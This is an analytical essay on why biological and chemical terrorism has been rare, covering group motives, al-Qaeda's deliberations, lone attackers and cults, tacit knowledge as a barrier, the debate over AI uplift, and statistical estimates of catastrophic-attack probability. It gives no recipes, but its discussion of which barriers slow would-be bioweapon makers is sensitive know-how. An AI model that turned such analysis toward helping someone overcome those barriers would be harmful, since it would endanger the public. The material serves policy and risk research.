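Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012) tested the religious explanation statistically in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, using public data on terrorist organisations around the world to see which kinds of group pursued CBRN weapons. Religious ideology made no significant difference. Groups with many alliances were more likely to pursue these weapons, as were groups in authoritarian countries with relatively strong links to the wider world.

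That result undermines the simplest version of the "new terrorism" argument, but not Hoffman's main claim, because he was comparing how many people groups killed rather than which weapons they sought. START says only that the "mere possession" of a religious ideology does not predict pursuit of CBRN weapons. That category is broad enough to include both a doomsday cult and a nationalist movement that also has a religious programme. Few groups of any kind pursue these weapons, so a real but modest effect could also go undetected.

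Binder's counts don't show whether Islamists and cults are overrepresented in CBRN terrorism. These groups were behind 41 percent of START's CBRN events and 34 percent of the attacks, but we would need to compare those figures with their share of all terrorist groups, or of all terrorist attacks, over the same 35 years.

The finding about alliances may mean that allies pass on knowledge and materials, or that ambitious groups seek both allies and unusual weapons. A later study, *Breaking taboos*, examined the behavior of 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012, as well as where they operated. Groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. Perhaps a group that breaks one taboo finds it easier to break another, but a few very violent groups that did both could produce the same result. Officials blamed al-Qaeda in Iraq, for example, for attacking a Shia shrine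 in Samarra a year before the group bombed civilians with chlorine.

A research brief from START found that the groups most likely to pursue CBRN weapons had killed many people, had many allies and operated in wealthy countries. These traits did not necessarily predict whether a group could acquire a weapon. The link with past killing suggests that groups do not seek these weapons mainly for publicity.

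Kate Ivanova and Todd Sandler's 2007 article *CBRN Attack Perpetrators* studied incidents instead of groups, using regressions on the Monterey data. It concluded that religious cults and groups with a transnational orientation posed the greatest CBRN threat. Income per head did not explain attacks by nationalists or by religious fundamentalists and cults, which fits poorly with START's finding about wealthy countries. The two findings are hard to compare because a group can pursue a weapon for years without causing an incident. The Monterey data also contain hoaxes and crimes, and Aum's many attacks could account for much of the result for cults.

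Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2019) argue in *Choose Your Weapon* that a terrorist group's goals and size explain most of why some groups rely more on guns and others on bombs. If so, terrorists choose weapons for practical reasons, and a group might adopt a chemical that suited its aims and that it had the people to make, but it would need a reason to prefer the chemical to a bomb it already had.

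### Al-Qaeda's deliberations

Outsiders know more about al-Qaeda's thinking than about most groups', partly because reporters and soldiers found its papers in Afghanistan after 2001. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. Osama bin Laden told interviewers that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty, and he later described them as a deterrent. Mustafa Hamid, an Egyptian veteran of the Afghan war, wrote that al-Qaeda's leaders, whom he knew well, had disagreed about whether to seek them.

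The best-known religious ruling came from Nasir al-Fahd, a Saudi cleric outside the leadership. In May 2003 he argued that Muslims could use weapons of mass destruction against Americans if there was no other way to defeat them. His argument rested largely on retaliation in kind, which he reasoned could justify killing about ten million people. After the Saudi authorities arrested him, he withdrew his rulings on television that November, though nobody can know how freely. Zawahiri nevertheless used similar arguments in a 2008 book.

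Al-Qaeda had spent years trying to obtain these weapons, and had lost its laboratory in Afghanistan, before al-Fahd wrote his ruling. The ruling therefore cannot have caused the programme, and probably served to justify it to other Muslims. Al-Qaeda's leaders seem to have cared about their supporters' opinion, but they argued for mass killing rather than give it up.

The journalist Ron Suskind reported in a 2006 book that a cell had planned to release cyanide gas in the New York subway, and that Zawahiri cancelled the attack in early 2003, about six weeks beforehand. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, told much the same story in his 2007 memoir. So did Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who had led the agency's work on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, in 2010. Zawahiri reportedly explained that he had something better in mind.

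The three accounts agree, but they are not independent because they all rely on what the CIA had heard. Nobody has published the underlying intelligence or tested it in court. New York's police said in 2006 that they had known of the threat and taken precautions, which shows that they took the warning seriously but not that it was accurate. It is well established that the CIA believed the plot existed, and plausible that it did. The reason for cancelling it is much less certain, because it comes from a second-hand report of what one man said.

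If the reported words are accurate, Zawahiri rejected the plan because he expected more from another one, not out of restraint. He may also have been hiding that the cell was not ready, and no better attack followed.

*Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which compares the programmes of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, treats leadership as one of three conditions for using such weapons, along with access to materials and technical skill. A leader can therefore stop an attack, but his approval is not enough to cause one. Harmouch (2026) argues that conditions are now far more permissive and that the technical barriers are eroding, so the intentions of al-Qaeda's leaders matter more than they did.

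### Attackers with no supporters to lose

Jenkins did not think his argument applied to everyone. In 1977 he wrote that people with severe mental illness, usually acting alone, were potential nuclear terrorists if one considered only intentions, because they had been behind many known schemes of mass murder. But he also considered them the least able to build a weapon, and thought this would change only if their abilities improved enormously or something made "the task much easier to accomplish".

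Robert Blitzer, formerly the FBI's head of domestic counter-terrorism, similarly told Congress in 1998 that most of the people behind American chemical and biological incidents were either right-wing extremists or unstable loners with personal grievances (quoted in Tucker). A loner has no followers to offend or territory to lose, and if he expects to die he has little to fear from the police.

A few such people have killed many others with the means available to them. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a German airline pilot, deliberately crashed his plane in the French Alps, killing the 149 other people on board. He had no cause and left no message for the public. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, had discussed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in his manifesto but used a bomb and guns, another example of the preference for reliable weapons. Lubitz is more worrying because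 his job gave him the means to kill many people and he seems not to have cared about publicity or supporters.

Apocalyptic cults may not care what outsiders think of them. Aum Shinrikyo is the main example of one that attacked strangers with chemical and biological agents. Most apocalyptic believers never attack anyone, and the cults at Jonestown and in Uganda killed their own members.

People who want to kill most or all of humanity are rarer still. The clearest biological case is R.I.S.E., a small group that two college students founded in Chicago. They planned to kill most of the human race with bacteria and repopulate the earth with their friends. One of them had access to laboratories and had begun growing cultures. Two recruits went to the police, who arrested the founders in January 1972, and nobody fell ill. The leaders of both R.I.S.E. and Aum expected to survive, so neither group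 wanted everyone dead.

A man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 came closer to that. He had written that nobody should be born and that life itself should end. He used a car bomb, which killed him and injured four other people.

No incident database records whether an attacker wanted to kill everyone, so researchers cannot calculate how often such attackers appear. R.I.S.E. and Aum are the two best-documented groups that worked with pathogens while hoping for death on that scale, or about one group every 25 years. That figure omits people who wanted the same thing but never reached a laboratory, and there could be many more of them. Two recruits exposed R.I.S.E., but a person working alone would have no recruits who could expose them.

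### If the weapons were easier to make

The preference for guns and bombs would weaken first, because it depends directly on how hard the alternatives are. It would not disappear, because a chemical that is easy to make can still blow away in the wind, and most groups would still have little use for a slow-acting pathogen. Hoffman (1997), in *Terrorism and WMD*, observed that groups also tend to imitate what has worked for others. One successful attack might therefore change their habits more than a better recipe would.

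If weapons became easier to acquire, fear of losing supporters should restrain terrorists almost as much as before, since it does not depend on technology. It might restrain them even more from using a contagious disease, which could spread to the people they claim to defend. Groups with something to lose would also still fear retaliation, although an attacker who expected his outbreak to pass for a natural one would fear it less. The wish for publicity was already a weak restraint by 2001, and easier access to weapons would not strengthen it.

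Peter Bergen, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), argues that terrorists after 2001 managed only crude, low-lethality weapons, but that AI and synthetic biology will probably let them create pathogens. Many groups might then be able to get a pathogen, but most would still have reasons not to release it. Loners and apocalyptic cults have fewer such reasons, and lack of ability has probably done more to stop them than to stop ordinary terrorist groups. An estimate based on how al-Qaeda or the IRA behaved would therefore understate how much the risk from loners and cults could grow if weapons became easier to make.

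## How far technical difficulty has held attacks down

Instructions for most laboratory techniques in biology have been public for decades, yet the loners and cults who might want to kill many people have hardly ever caused illness with a pathogen. Some researchers conclude that the barrier is practical skill, which spreads much more slowly than information. Others think a determined amateur can learn enough from written guidance. Skill may also matter less than both sides suppose, because hardly anyone who has it wants to use it for mass killing.

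### Skill that instructions leave out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has made the fullest case that the skill required is a barrier to attacks, based on interviews with former staff of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she describes tacit knowledge as know-how gained at the laboratory bench that people often cannot put into words. A biologist may see that a culture is healthy, for example, without being able to explain how they can tell. She adds that the skill is specific to the organism, so experience with anthrax helps little with plague, and a group that fails with one agent and switches to another mostly has to start again.

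Some of this knowledge belongs to groups. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* distinguishes between personal skill, a team's collective knowledge, and an organisation's working habits. A team's collective knowledge tends to disappear when the team splits up. A lone attacker could have only personal skill.

Her best example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that designed it sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years.

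Even well-funded experts also needed years to move from civilian to weapons work. According to Hear This Idea, leading Soviet virologists at a new facility spent about five years learning weapons work, even with weapons scientists from elsewhere to train them. American veterans of such work told Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades, having started with nobody to learn from. Both figures are rough because they rely on memory and a loosely defined threshold.

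*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that management can help or stall a programme, and that secrecy makes learning harder because staff can share less. It finds the same constraints in South Africa's programme and in Aum Shinrikyo. A secret programme also needs a site where staff can test their work undisturbed, and the threat of an inspection or a police visit has led several programmes to stop or move.

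Kathleen Vogel, who has written with Ouagrham-Gormley, made a related criticism of American threat assessments in a 2013 talk. According to Patel's write-up, she said analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge the work requires. More recently, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel accepted that AI could become a concern for weapons development but called the possibility distant.

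### What struggling state programmes show

*Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) counts only about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since 1900. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never had an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed the means to spread agents on a large scale, and the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people over more than six decades.

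Cross and Carus attribute this mainly to governments seeing little military use for these weapons, rather than to technical difficulty. That would also explain why so many programmes stayed small. A programme with 50 staff and little government interest may fail at something that a serious effort could achieve. The American and Soviet experience is better evidence of difficulty, since both governments invested heavily and still progressed slowly.

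Armies also set themselves a harder task than most terrorists do. They wanted weapons that would work predictably over large areas, whereas the cult in Oregon only wanted to make diners ill. The state programmes are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to kill thousands of people than of how hard it is to carry out a small poisoning.

Some former weapons scientists initially called the work easy. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters, Ouagrham-Gormley recalls, she asked a Russian scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said they could, but changed his mind when she asked him to describe each stage of the process. Former American weapons scientists did the same. These reversals show that quick expert opinions can be unreliable. They are weaker evidence that the work is hard, because people who list every step of almost any project find more obstacles than they expected.

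### Practitioners' reasons for rarity

For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They said attacks are rare mainly because biological weapons are hard to make and work poorly as weapons. An attacker cannot control when or where a virus spreads, and can hardly vaccinate their own side without being discovered. For nearly any purpose, a bomb, a gun, a chemical or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. Olvera adds that AI makes those alternatives easier too, so it may not make biological weapons relatively more attractive.

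Her second essay, *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times themselves. Biological materials are fragile, and a stray microbe can multiply and ruin a culture. An amateur in a garage might not understand for weeks, or ever, why his work kept failing.

A reader who had worked with DNA replied that Olvera's essay exaggerates the difficulty. The reader wrote that most of the tasks it describes require only steady hands and first-year university science, and that Aum Shinrikyo was unusually incompetent. Experienced practitioners may well overestimate the difficulty of skills that took them years to learn. But the reader was judging individual tasks, while Olvera's argument is mostly about completing a long series of them.

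Two of her experts also estimated how many Americans have the skills and resources to misuse viral genomes, and their answers differ by a factor of more than 100. Matt Sharkey of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, or 9,000 to 30,000 if industry is included. Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed most about how hard one late step is and whether colleagues would notice a secret project.

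Montague's figure is probably too low because he treated know-how and equipment as independent. He assumed that one person in ten has the necessary know-how and that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, then multiplied the two fractions. But people with the know-how are more likely than others to work in those laboratories. If all of them did, his estimate would rise to between 400 and 700.

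This disagreement affects what we can infer from the absence of attacks. Nobody is known to have attacked people with a virus built from its genome. Suppose that 50 Americans had been capable of it throughout the past 25 years, and that one capable person in a thousand tried each year. We would expect about one attempt, so seeing none would be unsurprising. With 20,000 capable people, the same willingness would have produced about 500 attempts. If Sharkey is closer to the truth, then, thousands of people could carry out such an attack and almost none of them want to, whereas if Montague is, we can infer very little about what capable people want.

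### The case that amateurs can learn

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the need for tacit knowledge is not a dependable barrier. Their main example is Anders Breivik, who built the bomb he used in Norway in 2011. He had no scientific training but completed several difficult chemical syntheses using information from the internet. He kept notes, partly as a record and partly as a guide for others. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, points out that, according to these notes, Breivik had to choose between methods and solve unexpected problems, which is much more than following a recipe.

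Brent and McKelvey also review past efforts to document how scientists produce contagious viruses, and argue that people can put the important parts into words. They report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a laboratory task with a virus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that AI systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge.

The Breivik case is good evidence that persistence can replace formal training in a demanding technical project. It is less clear that this holds for biology. Brent and McKelvey say that his work was easily more complex than the routine laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. Even if that is true, biology is difficult in other ways. Organisms can die, mutate or be outcompeted by a stray microbe, problems that do not arise with chemicals. A bomb-maker can also find out quickly whether his explosive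 works, while Aum Shinrikyo sprayed harmless liquid around Tokyo without knowing what was wrong with it.

Breivik is also a single case that the paper chose because he succeeded. To estimate how often amateurs succeed, we would need to know how many people attempted something similar and gave up.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey treat tacit knowledge as something that people cannot easily express, so it stops being tacit once somebody writes it down. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this covers only one kind of tacit knowledge, that people are unaware of some of their own skills, and that written advice is of limited use to a beginner who cannot tell when it is wrong. Jasper Götting, of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, suggests that some knowledge may seem tacit only because people need years of experience to hold so many scattered facts in mind, which he argues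 an AI model can do without it. He may be right about diagnosing a failed experiment, but access to those facts doesn't give anyone manual skill.

### What START knows about perpetrators

Binder reports that education is unknown for 393 of the 541 people in START's database of individual perpetrators, which limits what the database can show about how much skill an attacker needs.

| Highest education | People | Share of the 148 with known education |
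|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 5 | 3% |
| High school | 38 | 26% |
| Some undergraduate study | 51 | 34% |
| Some postgraduate study | 54 | 36% |
| Unknown | 393 | |

Of the people in the database whose education is known, 54, or more than a third, had done some postgraduate study. If none of the 393 whose education is unknown had done any, the share would be only 10 percent. The true figure is probably well below a third, because press reports tend not to mention an ordinary education. Japan has 28 people in the database, and if many of them are Aum's well-documented scientists, that one group makes up a sizeable part of the 54.

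These figures are compatible with Binder's view that most perpetrators lack the relevant skills. A postgraduate degree may be in an unrelated subject, and even a biology degree doesn't give someone experience with a particular pathogen.

Few people in the database tried to work with infectious organisms. It lists 245 people who pursued or used a biological agent, and slightly more than half of them pursued toxins, so at most about 120 people since 1932 sought only infectious agents.

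If skill is the main barrier, plotters with relevant training should have got much further than equally determined plotters without it, but Binder's summary does not compare plotters' education with their results.

### Earlier waves of wider access

Ouagrham-Gormley notes that since the 1980s people have expected each new technology to put biological weapons within reach of amateurs. DNA synthesis and gene editing both prompted such warnings before AI did. Three developments since the 1990s allow a rough test of this expectation.

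The number of events START recorded declined even as the internet gave billions of people access to scientific papers and laboratory manuals, and the recent biological attacks all used toxins. This suggests that a shortage of information was not the main barrier to attacks.

The price of custom DNA fell from several dollars per letter around 2000 to roughly ten cents or less. In 2017 scientists built a horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, from DNA that cost about $100,000. That removed one obstacle, the need to obtain a sample of the virus. But they were experienced, so their success doesn't show that an amateur could have done the same.

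The number of trained biologists has also grown without a rise in attacks, which suggests that most people with the skill do not want to use it for harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that American universities now award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, up from roughly 6,000 in 2000. However, few of these graduates have worked with dangerous pathogens, and the United States tightened its rules on who may do so after the 2001 anthrax letters. People who finish a doctorate also have careers to lose, so their restraint is a poor guide to what an isolated, angry person would do with the same ability.

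These developments are strong evidence that a lack of information was not the only thing holding attackers back, but weaker evidence that the next technology will make no difference. If an attacker has to overcome several obstacles, removing one may have no visible effect while the others remain. Infectious attacks were also so rare that a modest increase in the risk could have gone unnoticed.

### Telling the explanations apart

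Skill may still be the limiting factor, but attacks could also have declined because policing improved, fewer groups wanted these weapons, or would-be attackers chose easier ones.

Better policing is the easiest of these explanations to check, and the evidence for it is mixed. If police had simply caught more plotters, foiled plots should have increased as attacks fell. START's data fit this pattern only until 2005. After that, plots that never reached an attempt also became less common. Police may still have deterred people from starting plots, but policing cannot explain why the Islamic State made no known biological attacks while it controlled Mosul.

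Deaths from terrorism peaked in 2015, long after the number of events START recorded had begun to fall, so a general decline in terrorism doesn't fit the timing. A decline in the few groups that want these weapons fits better, since so few groups were behind the surges in attacks. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on such risks, told Transformer that most people do not want to commit terrorism, and that those who do rarely have deep biological expertise.

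A preference for easier weapons is hard to distinguish from a lack of skill, because a plotter who gives up on a pathogen and buys a gun has been stopped by the effort involved. The evidence in the table below could help tell the two explanations apart.

| Main reason for few attacks | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Skill is scarce | Plotters with relevant laboratory experience get much further than others who are equally determined |
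| Policing improved | Plots increase in places where enforcement weakens |
| Fewer groups want these weapons | Captured papers and informants' reports show fewer groups even discussing them |
| Attackers prefer easier weapons | Case files show that many bombers and gunmen looked into poisons or pathogens first |

Researchers could collect some of this evidence by interviewing imprisoned or released perpetrators. Binder says such interviews would considerably improve START's data on individuals but would be expensive and raise ethical problems. Court reports written before sentencing often contain the necessary biographical detail, but privacy rules usually keep them closed.

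Even complete files might not settle the question for biological attacks. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, too few to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier. There are enough chemical plots for a proper comparison, but the findings would apply only partly to biological attacks.

The US government stopped funding START's CBRN data project in 2024, according to Arnold and Mauroni's *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026). The team still gathers information but no longer has the resources to maintain the database.

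## Estimating a probability from few or no events

Biological attacks have been too few to show why they are rare, but anyone planning for a large one still needs an estimate of its probability. In the 35 years from 1990 to 2024, there was no confirmed biological attack by a non-state actor that killed at least 100 people. Dividing zero attacks by 35 years gives a rate of zero, which can't be right unless such an attack is impossible. Statisticians have better methods for estimating a rate from zero events, but the results for this case differ about sixfold.

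### No attacks in 35 years

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that attacks happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ attacks a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

If attacks averaged one per decade, the chance of a 35-year gap would be 3 percent, so a rate that high is hard to believe. If they averaged one per century, the chance would be 70 percent.

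The rule of three gives the rate at which the 35-year gap would have a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/35. Since ln(20) is almost exactly 3, the rate is about 3/35, or 8.6 percent a year. This is an upper bound with 95 percent confidence, not a best guess.

For a best guess, we need a prior. Laplace's rule treats every yearly probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before we look at the data. After *s* attacks in *n* years, it estimates the chance of an attack in the next year as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which amounts to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without. Here the estimate is 1/37, or 2.7 percent a year.

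The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near zero. In effect it adds half an imaginary attack to the count, so the estimate is 0.5/35, or 1.4 percent a year.

Laplace's rule gives nearly double the Jeffreys figure from the same data, purely because of the prior. After 350 years without an attack, both estimates would be about a tenth as large, but Laplace's would still be nearly double the other. Laplace's prior is harder to defend here, since nobody thought in advance that the yearly chance of such an attack was as likely to be above 50 percent as below it. But the Jeffreys prior is also a general-purpose choice that uses no knowledge of terrorism.

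Laplace's rule implies a 22 percent chance of at least one such attack in the next ten years, and the Jeffreys prior implies 12 percent. A rate at the rule-of-three limit would imply 58 percent.

### Other windows and other units

The count starts in 1990 only because START's data begin then. It is also zero from 1970 in the GTD data that Tin and colleagues used, and from 1900 in Carus's confirmed cases.

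| Method | Per year, from 1990 | Per year, from 1900 | Per biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 8.6% | 2.4% | 11% |
| Laplace's rule | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The longer window cuts every annual figure by more than two thirds, but the lower figures hold today only if the years before 1990 are a fair guide to the present. Far fewer people could grow a pathogen in 1910, so the absence of attacks then is weak evidence of what people can do now. The older record is also less certain. If the Polish resistance did kill 200 Germans with biological agents, the count since 1900 is one instead of zero, and Laplace's estimate doubles to 1.6 percent.

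The last column uses the 28 biological attacks in START's data as the exposure. Multiplying its upper bound of 3/28 by the average of 0.8 attacks a year gives 8.6 percent again. Counting by attack therefore doesn't change the annual forecast if the rate of attacks stays the same, but it helps when that rate might change. If the number of attacks doubled and each was no more likely to succeed, the annual bound would double too.

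However, many of the 28 attacks used toxins, and some of the attackers did not want mass deaths, so not all 28 were serious attempts to kill 100 people. Suppose that only five attackers intended to kill that many and had any chance of doing so. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 percent. (The rule of three would give 60 percent, but it is a poor approximation for so few attempts.) The record therefore constrains the frequency of such attacks much more tightly than a capable attacker's chance of success.

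### Using small attacks to estimate large ones

The methods so far count only attacks above a threshold. Tail models also use the death tolls of smaller attacks. They fit a curve to the sizes of past attacks and extend it to sizes that are rare or have not yet been seen. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) points out that seismologists do this with earthquakes because small and large earthquakes follow the same curve and have the same physical cause.

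The curve is usually a power law. If it has exponent *a*, the chance that an attack that kills at least *m* people kills at least *x* is

$$P(X \ge x \mid X \ge m) = \left(\frac{x}{m}\right)^{-(a-1)}$$

With an exponent of 2.4, an attack that kills at least 10 people has a 0.16 percent chance of killing at least 1,000. With an exponent of 2 the chance is 1 percent, and with 1.5 it is 10 percent. A small error in the exponent therefore changes the estimated probability a lot, and the effect grows as *x* gets further above *m*.

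To apply this to the 100-death case, suppose that the anthrax letters, counted as one attack, were the only biological attack since 1990 to kill at least five people. That is one attack in 35 years. The yearly chance of an attack with at least 100 deaths is then about 0.04 percent with an exponent of 2.4, and about 0.6 percent with an exponent of 1.5. Both are lower than the Jeffreys estimate because, under the curve, most attacks that kill at least five people kill far fewer than 100. But these figures rely on a single attack and on an exponent that has to come from other data.

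*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) estimated power-law exponents from a database maintained by the RAND Corporation and MIPT, an Oklahoma institute. For deaths from all kinds of terrorist attack since 1968, it found an exponent of 2.38, based on 547 attacks that each killed at least 12 people. For chemical and biological attacks it found 1.5, which implies a far heavier tail, but that estimate is based on only 19 attacks and counts injuries as well as deaths.

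The 19 attacks average 274 casualties each, which implies about 5,200 in total. The Tokyo subway attack accounts for 5,012 of these, a count that Clauset and colleagues call erroneously high. The error has little effect on the exponent because the method uses the logarithms of the sizes. Replacing 5,012 with about 1,000 raises the exponent only slightly above 1.5. The small sample is a bigger problem, and the exponent's standard error is 0.2. The sample must also omit the Oregon poisoning, which had 751 victims, since the other 18 attacks caused fewer than 200 casualties in total.

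### Could anyone have expected 11 September?

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely an attack as deadly as the one on New York in 2001 had been. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the New York attack, and fitted curves to the rest. To allow for chance, they resampled the data at random 10,000 times and fitted curves to each sample.

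A simpler version of their calculation shows how it works. In those 40 years, 994 attacks killed at least 10 people. With an exponent of 2.4, each had about a 0.04 percent chance of killing at least 2,749, the toll they used for New York. Multiplying that chance by the 994 attacks gives 0.38 expected attacks of that size, which the Poisson formula converts to a 32 percent chance of at least one.

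The full method gave 30 to 35 percent with a power law, 19 percent with a stretched exponential, and 11 percent with a log-normal curve. The data were not enough to tell which curve was right. In 2007 Clauset and his colleagues had rejected the log-normal, but a different test on the later data found it as plausible as the power law. Using the GTD instead raised the power-law estimate to 53 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 12 to 85 percent. The attack was not extremely unlikely under any of the curves, but their estimates would differ far more for an attack a thousand times larger.

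Clauset and Woodard also estimated, for each type of weapon, the chance of an attack killing at least 2,749 people over the 40 years. The chance was 2.3 percent for chemical and biological weapons, with an interval from 0 to 8.5 percent, and 37 percent for explosives. Deaths from chemical and biological attacks had a heavy tail, but these attacks were so rare that explosives were still much more likely to cause an attack that deadly.

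The three curves gave a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021 if terrorism continued at its 2007 level. No such attack happened, but all three curves had made that the more likely outcome, so it does little to test them.

### The largest attack in each half-year

Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, used extreme value theory, which models only the largest event in each period. They took the deadliest day of terrorism in every six months from 1968 to 2006 and fitted this formula for the chance that the maximum is no greater than *x*:

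$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Here μ sets the location of the curve, σ its spread and ξ the weight of its tail. The size of an attack has an upper limit if ξ is negative and no limit if ξ is positive. Mohtadi and Murshid got a positive value from the raw death counts and a negative one from their logarithms, so the same data supported opposite conclusions about whether a limit exists. Their estimates of the yearly chance of a day with 10,000 deaths ranged from 0 to 6 percent.

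For CBRN weapons, they compiled 450 incidents from 1950 to 2005 and used those from 1977 onwards. Deaths varied too little between incidents for the method to work, so they used casualties (deaths plus injuries).

| Casualties in one day | Yearly chance, CBRN | Yearly chance, conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 28% | 56% |
| 5,000 or more | 11% | 10% |
| 10,000 or more | 8% | 3% |

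The table suggests that conventional weapons cause most attacks with 1,000 casualties and CBRN weapons most of those with 10,000. But its figure of 28 percent a year for CBRN attacks with 1,000 casualties now looks too high. At that rate, we would expect such an attack in about five of the 19 years from 2006 to 2024, and the chance of having one or none would be under 2 percent. The only clear case in the databases seems to be the Japanese frozen-food poisoning of 2013. The figures for larger attacks could still be right, since 19 years without a 10,000-casualty attack would be unsurprising even at 8 percent a year.

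In *Developing Risk Metrics*, a related article on attacks on food, Mohtadi (2009) concluded that the average time between catastrophic CBRN attacks was shrinking every year. START's event counts show no such increase in frequency.

### From one incident a year to human extinction

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, extended a power law much further, to attacks that could end humanity. The calculation has three steps:

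1. About one biological attack happens each year.
2. The chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is *x*<sup>−0.5</sup>. For 5 billion people, that is about 1 in 70,000.
3. One in ten attacks of that size leads to extinction, for example because society breaks down afterwards.

Multiplying these gives an annual extinction risk from bioterrorism of 1.4 in a million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the method naive and their estimates initial guesses.

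The first two steps conflict with the record, which contains no attack that killed more than 100 people in 35 years. They imply that one attack in ten kills that many, which gives the model a yearly rate of 10 percent for such attacks, or three or four in 35 years. At that rate, the chance of seeing none is 3 percent. The rate is above the rule-of-three limit of 8.6 percent.

One reason is that the formula in the second step assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents counted in the first step killed anyone. Counting only fatal incidents would divide the final estimate by about 40.

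The exponent of 0.5 is a bigger weakness. It matches the 1.5 that Clauset and colleagues found for chemical and biological weapons, since the formula subtracts one. If it came from there, it describes casualties rather than deaths in 19 attacks, and most of those casualties were people who sought help in Tokyo. The paper's example mixes casualties with deaths, comparing attacks with more than 1,000 casualties, such as Aum Shinrikyo's, with an attack that kills one person.

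The table shows how the result changes with the exponent when the other steps stay the same.

| Exponent in step 2 | Where it comes from | Annual extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | One standard error lower | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.5 | The published calculation | 1 in 700,000 |
| 0.7 | One standard error higher | 1 in 62 million |
| 1.4 | Deaths from all terrorism | 1 in 380 trillion |

An estimate that changes several thousandfold within one standard error is almost uninformative. The deadliest confirmed biological attack by a non-state actor in these databases killed only a few people, and the calculation extrapolates the curve to a death toll about a billion times larger.

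Millett and Snyder-Beattie also give two estimates that don't use past attacks. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median answer was a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. For the second estimate, they start from the risk of a pandemic caused by research on dangerous pathogens, through accident or misuse, and assume that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would cause extinction, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. This gives an annual extinction risk of between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million.

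They argue that uncertainty this large should not reassure anyone. If there is a 1 percent chance that the true annual risk is 1 in 1,000, that possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the average, about seven times their power-law figure. The argument is sound, but the answer depends on how much weight someone gives to the high-risk possibilities, and 19 attacks are too few to determine that.

### Independence and a constant rate

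All the estimates from past attacks assume that the attacks are roughly independent. According to Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, discussants of the 2013 paper questioned this assumption. Clauset and colleagues had themselves written that many attacks are obviously correlated. Groups attack in campaigns, copy each other and stop when police catch them.

Correlation between attacks makes a record with no events weaker evidence than it looks. If Aum's six biological targets count as one test, START's 28 attacks fall to 23, and the upper bound on the probability per attack rises from 11 to 13 percent. A forecast for the next decade that ignores correlation can also be too narrow, because one capable group could carry out several large attacks after a long gap.

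A constant rate is the more doubtful assumption. Clauset and Woodard accept that it probably fails over long periods, and note that their results already include the effect of past policing. Mohtadi and Murshid let the curve change over time because terrorists adapt, but this assumes that the trend will continue. If AI makes more people capable of an attack, past years will be a poor guide to future risk, just as 1910 is a poor guide to risk today.

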